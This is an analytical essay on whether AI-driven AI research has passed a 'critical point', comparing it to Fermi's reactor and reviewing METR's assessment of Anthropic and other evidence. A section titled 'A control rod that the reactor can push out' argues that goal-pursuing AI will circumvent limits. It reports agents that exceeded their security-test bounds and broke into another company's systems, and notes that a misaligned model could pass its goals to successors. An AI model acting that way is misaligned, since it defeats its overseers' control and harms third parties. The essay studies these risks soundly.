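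Even if AI reaches one of these limits, it may already have far exceeded human abilities. In an imaginary conversation in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, one speaker says that stacking uranium must be safe because every such process eventually reaches a limit. The other replies that a bullet's speed has a limit too. The Hiroshima bomb is a more exact example, since it destroyed the city even though its reaction reached a limit with over 98 per cent of the uranium unused.

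A limit on growth doesn't by itself make the growth safe, but this doesn't show that the limit for AI is high. Chess programs play far better than any person, so human ability is no barrier in chess. However, a chess program can practise against itself without new data from the world.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists a wide range of possible ceilings on growth. Growth might stop at the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks, or of what the training data covers. It might also stop earlier because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Ord warns against assuming that any explosion would continue until AI was nearly perfect. Explosions that started from different systems might end at different levels.

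Estimates of how far the growth would go are rough judgements that depend heavily on σ. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, give about a 60 per cent chance that improvements in software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that they would compress more than ten. Forethought's note uses a higher threshold, a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training computing within a year and without new hardware, and gives it a 10 to 40 per cent chance.

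### Fermi's understanding and ours

If nobody can count on a low limit, people may have to control the growth themselves, as Fermi did. He had measured the pile's approach to the critical point, and he knew the physics well enough to predict what would happen beyond it. From the measurements alone, he could have estimated when the neutron count would stop levelling off, but he needed the physics to know that delayed neutrons would keep the growth slow and how much further he could safely go.

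Yudkowsky and Soares argue that understanding the reaction kept Chicago safe, since the pile had few of the precautions a modern regulator would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had wanted the experiment outside the city, but the building there was behind schedule. Arthur Compton did not ask the university's president for permission because he expected that the president would have to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think inspectors and handbooks would have been little use if nobody had known what made the uranium warm. They think people are very far from understanding AI even a fraction as well.

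Nuclear physicists had surprises too, because even good knowledge of a small chain reaction left out effects that mattered in a large one. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, which yielded about three times what its designers expected because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. The first large reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, shut itself down harmlessly within a day or so of reaching power in September 1944, because fission was producing xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons extremely well. Fermi's pile had run at too low a power, and for too short a time, to reveal this.

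For AI, the closest equivalent to Fermi's plot of foil readings would be a series of estimates of R_AI, which measures how strongly each improvement feeds into the next. Cunningham and colleagues write that estimating R_AI and projecting when it might reach 1 is arguably the most important measurement to make. The projection would be sensitive to small errors. Suppose R_AI appears to be 0.7 and is rising by 0.1 a year, and so should reach 1 in three years. If the estimates are all 0.2 too low, it will take only one year, and if they are all 0.2 too high, it will take five.

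People who expect gradual progress reply that they don't need Fermi's precision, because AI will visibly speed up research well before it can run away. Burtsev partly agrees, since he thinks developers might detect the change in R_AI before the most obvious acceleration. But in his worked example, the supercritical period was too mild for anyone to notice.

The warning could also appear in one measurement but not another. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the leading models' efficiency began to improve much faster in December 2025, but their final scores showed no significant change in trend. Ord adds that no finite record of past gains can show whether growth will eventually explode, because that depends on later gains.

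Most of the useful data is inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring the companies to report it. They also suggest that independent experts might work inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at power plants. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to inspectors applies here, because nuclear inspectors can check a plant against limits that physicists understand, and AI has no such limits yet. But inspectors could collect the measurements needed to work out those limits.

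### A control rod that the reactor can push out

Even a perfect forecast would not help if people could not act on it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky describes what is probably the most important difference between AI and a pile of uranium. An AI pursuing a goal has a reason to get around whatever is in its way, unless its goals rule that out, whereas the bricks in a pile do not push a cadmium rod back out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons.

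The argument holds as long as the limit makes the AI's task harder and the AI can do something about it, even if the AI does not resent the limit or want to survive. A cadmium control rod absorbs neutrons equally well at low and high reactor power, but a restriction that holds for one AI might fail for a more capable one. Success in controlling today's systems is therefore weaker evidence that later ones can be controlled than a control rod's success at low power is that it will work at high power.

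There is some evidence that AI can behave like this. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents security tests to complete separately. The agents worked together, went beyond the limits of the tests and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They treated a boundary as an obstacle to a task, which is the behaviour Yudkowsky's argument depends on. The incident does not show that AI would fight limits on its own growth, because the agents were not trying to improve themselves or resist being shut down.

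Unlike a neutron, an AI that helps to train its successor might pass on its goals. Ord warns, as do Chan and colleagues, that one badly aligned system could corrupt the systems that follow. But an AI whose goals included staying within limits might help people to enforce those limits, which uranium cannot do. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for an AI whose goals nobody has managed to set or check.

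People can also work around limits on growth. Burtsev includes researchers and companies in the loop, and they have goals whether or not the AI does. A company short of computing power will buy more chips or look for experiments that need less of it, and one facing a rule may look for an exception. Uranium, by contrast, does nothing to cool itself when heat slows its reaction. Shortages and rules are therefore likely to limit growth less over time, because both companies and capable AI would work to overcome them, while limits set by physics would stay the same.

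## Whether AI development is past the critical point now

AI research is past the critical point if each gain in AI ability raises research productivity more than enough to offset the added difficulty of further progress. Nobody has measured this directly. Burtsev writes that existing data do not separate the strength of the feedback from the growing difficulty of progress. Laboratories and outside evaluators have mostly measured how fast AI is improving and how much it helps researchers instead.

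### Two laboratories with the same speed-up

Two hypothetical laboratories both work twice as fast as they did before they had AI. Each new generation of AI leaves the remaining problems 10 per cent harder at both labs. It also makes research 20 per cent more productive at Lab A, but only 5 per cent more at Lab B. Neither lab hires anyone or buys more computers.

| Generations from now | Lab A's pace, compared with before AI | Lab B's pace, compared with before AI | Lab A's pace, compared with doing the same work without AI | Lab B's pace, compared with doing the same work without AI |
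|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 12.4 | 3.3 |

R_AI is about 1.9 at Lab A and 0.5 at Lab B, but an evaluator who visited today would measure the same speed-up at both. Coming back later and asking researchers how much AI helps them would not be enough either, because researchers at both labs would report more help than before, even though Lab B was slowing down. The evaluator would need to know whether the pace itself was rising, and how much of the rise came from new staff and computers.

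A good measurement of R_AI could show whether it is above 1 now, but not whether it will stay there. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that past gains cannot show whether growth will explode. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Someone using the economists' equation would conclude that it was heading for infinity on a definite date. But if the monthly rate simply keeps rising by 10 percentage points, ability grows about 310-fold in a year and never becomes infinite. It might also level off in the fourth month.

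### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

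The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

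METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI, and AI multiplies that by about 1.6. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a part in late 2025. It also listed reasons the whole estimate could be too high, including an unusually slow period before October 2025.

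It matters whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. Mowshowitz points out that, from publicly released models alone, someone could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's internal models make that harder to believe, and adding the newest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Continuing acceleration would raise the estimate, but so would one or two unusually good models, and METR's confidence interval easily covers both figures.

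### What a doubled pace implies

A subcritical process can also double the pace of research. Before AI gave much help, Anthropic's growing staff and computing power roughly made up for the growing difficulty of the work, and progress was fairly steady. Suppose they keep growing at the old rate, AI now helps too, and the pace settles at m times its old level. Research then uses up the easy improvements m times as fast. Growth in staff and computing makes up for one part in m of the added difficulty, as before, and AI has to make up for the rest. Burtsev's equation then gives

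R_AI = 1 − 1/m, or m = 1/(1 − R_AI).

This is the formula for a subcritical pile with a neutron source. A pile with a k of 0.5 settles at twice the level of its source, just as a laboratory with an R_AI of 0.5 settles at twice its old pace. On this reading, METR's central estimate of 1.9 implies an R_AI of 0.47. The estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 imply values from 0.09 to 0.66, all subcritical.

This calculation assumes that the pace has settled, but one year is too little data to establish that. The next table applies Burtsev's equation over two years, starting with the pace at twice its old level. It assumes that research effort from staff and computing doubles every year, and it leaves out the time each cycle of the loop takes.

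| R_AI | Pace now | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 6.7 | No finite value |

(In the last row the equation reaches infinity after about 22 months, which a real process with a minimum loop time could not do.)

The present figure is consistent with every row. Another year of data would rule out some of them, but an R_AI of 0.8 would still be hard to tell from an R_AI of 1, because the pace rises in both cases and METR's margin of error is wide. With an R_AI of 0.8, the pace would eventually level off at five times its old rate, an enormous change even though AI development would still be below the critical point.

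### How much faster are the researchers?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) draws a more alarming conclusion from the assessment. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more.

AI improves through better algorithms and through more training compute. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling that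 pace takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten times for the present because problems get harder more quickly at the faster pace.

A later post by Kaplan would lower her estimate somewhat. He wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities, and that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. If algorithms contributed 90 per cent of the earlier progress, they would need to improve only 2.1 times as fast to double the total, which would take about 4.5 times the labour. Kaplan does not say whether AI or people improved the algorithms. He also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so laboratories may still need new chips.

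Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. That agrees well with her estimate, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and pointed out that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

Anthropic's code output suggests a smaller effect. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A July note from METR (2026) estimates the effect if the code were as good as before. With half of researchers' time previously going to coding, a standard model makes them 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. Following Cotra's steps, algorithms would then improve about 1.7 times as fast and AI as a whole 1.3 to 1.5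 times as fast. The note assumes that AI helps only with code, so the true figure could be higher.

Cotra writes in her subtitle that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A doubled pace does not by itself show that acceleration will compound. Cotra herself argues that problems get harder, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the pace at twice its old level, and it could grow that way for years at a laboratory where R_AI never exceeds 0.5. She may well be right that the help will grow faster than that.

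### What Anthropic withheld

METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, which bears more directly on the critical point than the doubling does. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes this finding as covering the next year. If the finding is right, neither the growing difficulty of frontier research nor delays in testing will soon cancel out AI's help.

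Readers cannot check it, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, among other material. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also withheld estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of forecasts. An outsider would want almost exactly this information to estimate R_AI. The withheld evidence might make a stronger case than the published index, as Mowshowitz believes, but METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were uncertain how to read it.

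There was also a dispute about whether the speed-up had reached 2, the figure at which Anthropic's safety policy recognizes "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company's public report in August said that AI had made research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2 but called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. That matters for the company's commitments but little for whether AI research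 is critical, since a settled pace of 1.97 would mean an R_AI of 0.49 and a settled pace of 2 would mean 0.50.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". In Burtsev's account, the process could still be supercritical, because it can include people. But the finding probably means that much of AI's potential help is not yet reaching the next model.

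### Google DeepMind's opposite finding

A month before METR's assessment, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at the company, although AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reported that the laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

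A steady rate of progress is consistent with very different values of R_AI. If staff and computing had stopped growing, AI alone would have had to offset the hardening, and R_AI would be about 1. If they kept growing as before, they could have offset the hardening without AI, and R_AI would be close to 0. Google was adding computing power, so the second case is probably closer to the truth. But the hardening may have been worse than in the past, and AI's help could have hidden that.

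In late November The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. This could be true even though the index in the October report held steady. AI could have contributed a lot to each new model without making models improve any faster than before, and some of its contribution may have come after the report's data ended. The index is still stronger evidence than the interview, at least for the period it covers, because Kavukcuoglu gave no figure and was discussing his own company's success.

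The two companies may be in different positions. In Burtsev's model, one laboratory can turn AI's help into better models much more efficiently than another. The companies' indexes may also measure different things, in which case part of the contrast would disappear if both used the same test.

### Faster progress from other causes

The best-known measure of progress across companies is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that these horizons, measured largely on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original analysis, in March 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months. The longest horizon was about an hour then, and has since reached 27 hours on METR's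 newer, harder tasks.

The shorter doubling time is evidence that progress sped up, but a constant doubling time of 3.6 months would be ordinary exponential growth. Feedback from AI to AI research should keep shortening the doubling time, even without extra staff or computing. Time horizons also measure how long a task an AI can manage, not how quickly it can produce a better AI. Even if a model could complete a month-long project, producing a better model would still take another training run.

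Progress can speed up for reasons that have little to do with self-improvement. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that three had accelerated, apparently when companies introduced reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, a method that people invented. Someone who saw only the curves might have mistaken the change for the start of an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI adds that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. Choosing research questions is such a task, so a fast-rising curve may overstate how much AI is improving at research.

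### Estimates of the returns parameter

Economists study the same question by comparing how fast software has become more efficient with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. In Jones's equation, when research effort grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast, so dividing efficiency's growth rate by that of research effort gives λ/β. This ratio must exceed 1 for growth to speed up. If efficiency doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, the ratio is 1.5.

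The same record of progress can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on what counts as research effort. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, which is nearly 2.6 doublings. If effort is measured by the number of researchers, and that number doubles every year, the ratio is 2.6. If experimental computing power is the better measure, and it grows eightfold a year, or three doublings, the ratio is about 0.9. Both growth rates of effort are made up for illustration.

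Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the ratio for three areas of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Davidson and Houlden, in their forecast of how far an explosion in software could go, used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the probability is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the ratio exceeds 1 is about 58 per cent. People on both sides often write with far more confidence than that.

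These ratios also describe a future in which AI does all the research. While people still do some of it, an improvement in AI increases only the part of the labour that AI supplies. If AI supplies half of the research labour and the ratio is 1.5, R_AI is 0.75, assuming that human and AI labour can replace each other. To reach the critical point, AI would have to supply 83 per cent of the labour if the ratio is 1.2, and 53 per cent if it is 1.9.

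If Cotra is right that AI has made Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, AI already supplies about nine-tenths of the effective labour there. A ratio of 1.11 would then be enough for an R_AI of 1. But Cotra's calculation assumes that experiments matter as much as labour. If the supply of computing power is fixed, this assumption halves the effect of extra labour and raises the required ratio to about 2.2. All three central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite fall between 1.11 and 2.2. On these figures, AI research at Anthropic is already supercritical if experiments are not a constraint, and subcritical if they matter as much as Cotra supposes.

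There is good evidence that AI is speeding up research at one leading laboratory. If the pace there has levelled off, the doubling of progress looks more like a strongly multiplying subcritical process than a supercritical one, but nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it has. The published figures therefore do not establish whether AI has passed the critical point.

### What laboratories could publish

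Burtsev lists the quantities that would have to be measured to do better. Most of them are things a laboratory could estimate from its own records or from modest experiments:

- **How much better AI raises research productivity.** A laboratory could give similar teams different generations of its models and compare how much progress they make.
- **How much of that gain reaches the next model.** It could track how many of the improvements that AI proposes survive testing and become part of the model it trains next.
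- **How fast the work gets harder.** It could keep some researchers on an older model and see how much more effort each further improvement costs them.
- **How long the loop takes.** This is the generation time, which Ord wants laboratories to report.
- **How much progress comes from each unit of staff and computing.** Without this, nobody can tell feedback from spending.
- **How much laboratories gain from one another.** Several subcritical laboratories could be supercritical together, which an assessment of one company would miss.

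The experiments would be hard to run. In METR's (2026) study of software developers, a growing number refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who stayed were likely the ones AI helped least, which made the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure how long tasks took when developers ran several AI agents at once. Researchers at a leading laboratory might be just as unwilling to spend months with an old model. Comparing the newest model with its predecessor would be less of a burden on them and closer to what R_AI measures.

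Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it appears. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it could help other developers move faster, and a detailed account of its algorithms might do that. But R_AI is a ratio of two rates, and rivals could not learn from it how to build a better model. A company could let an outside evaluator calculate the ratio from private data every few months and publish only the result, with its margin of error.
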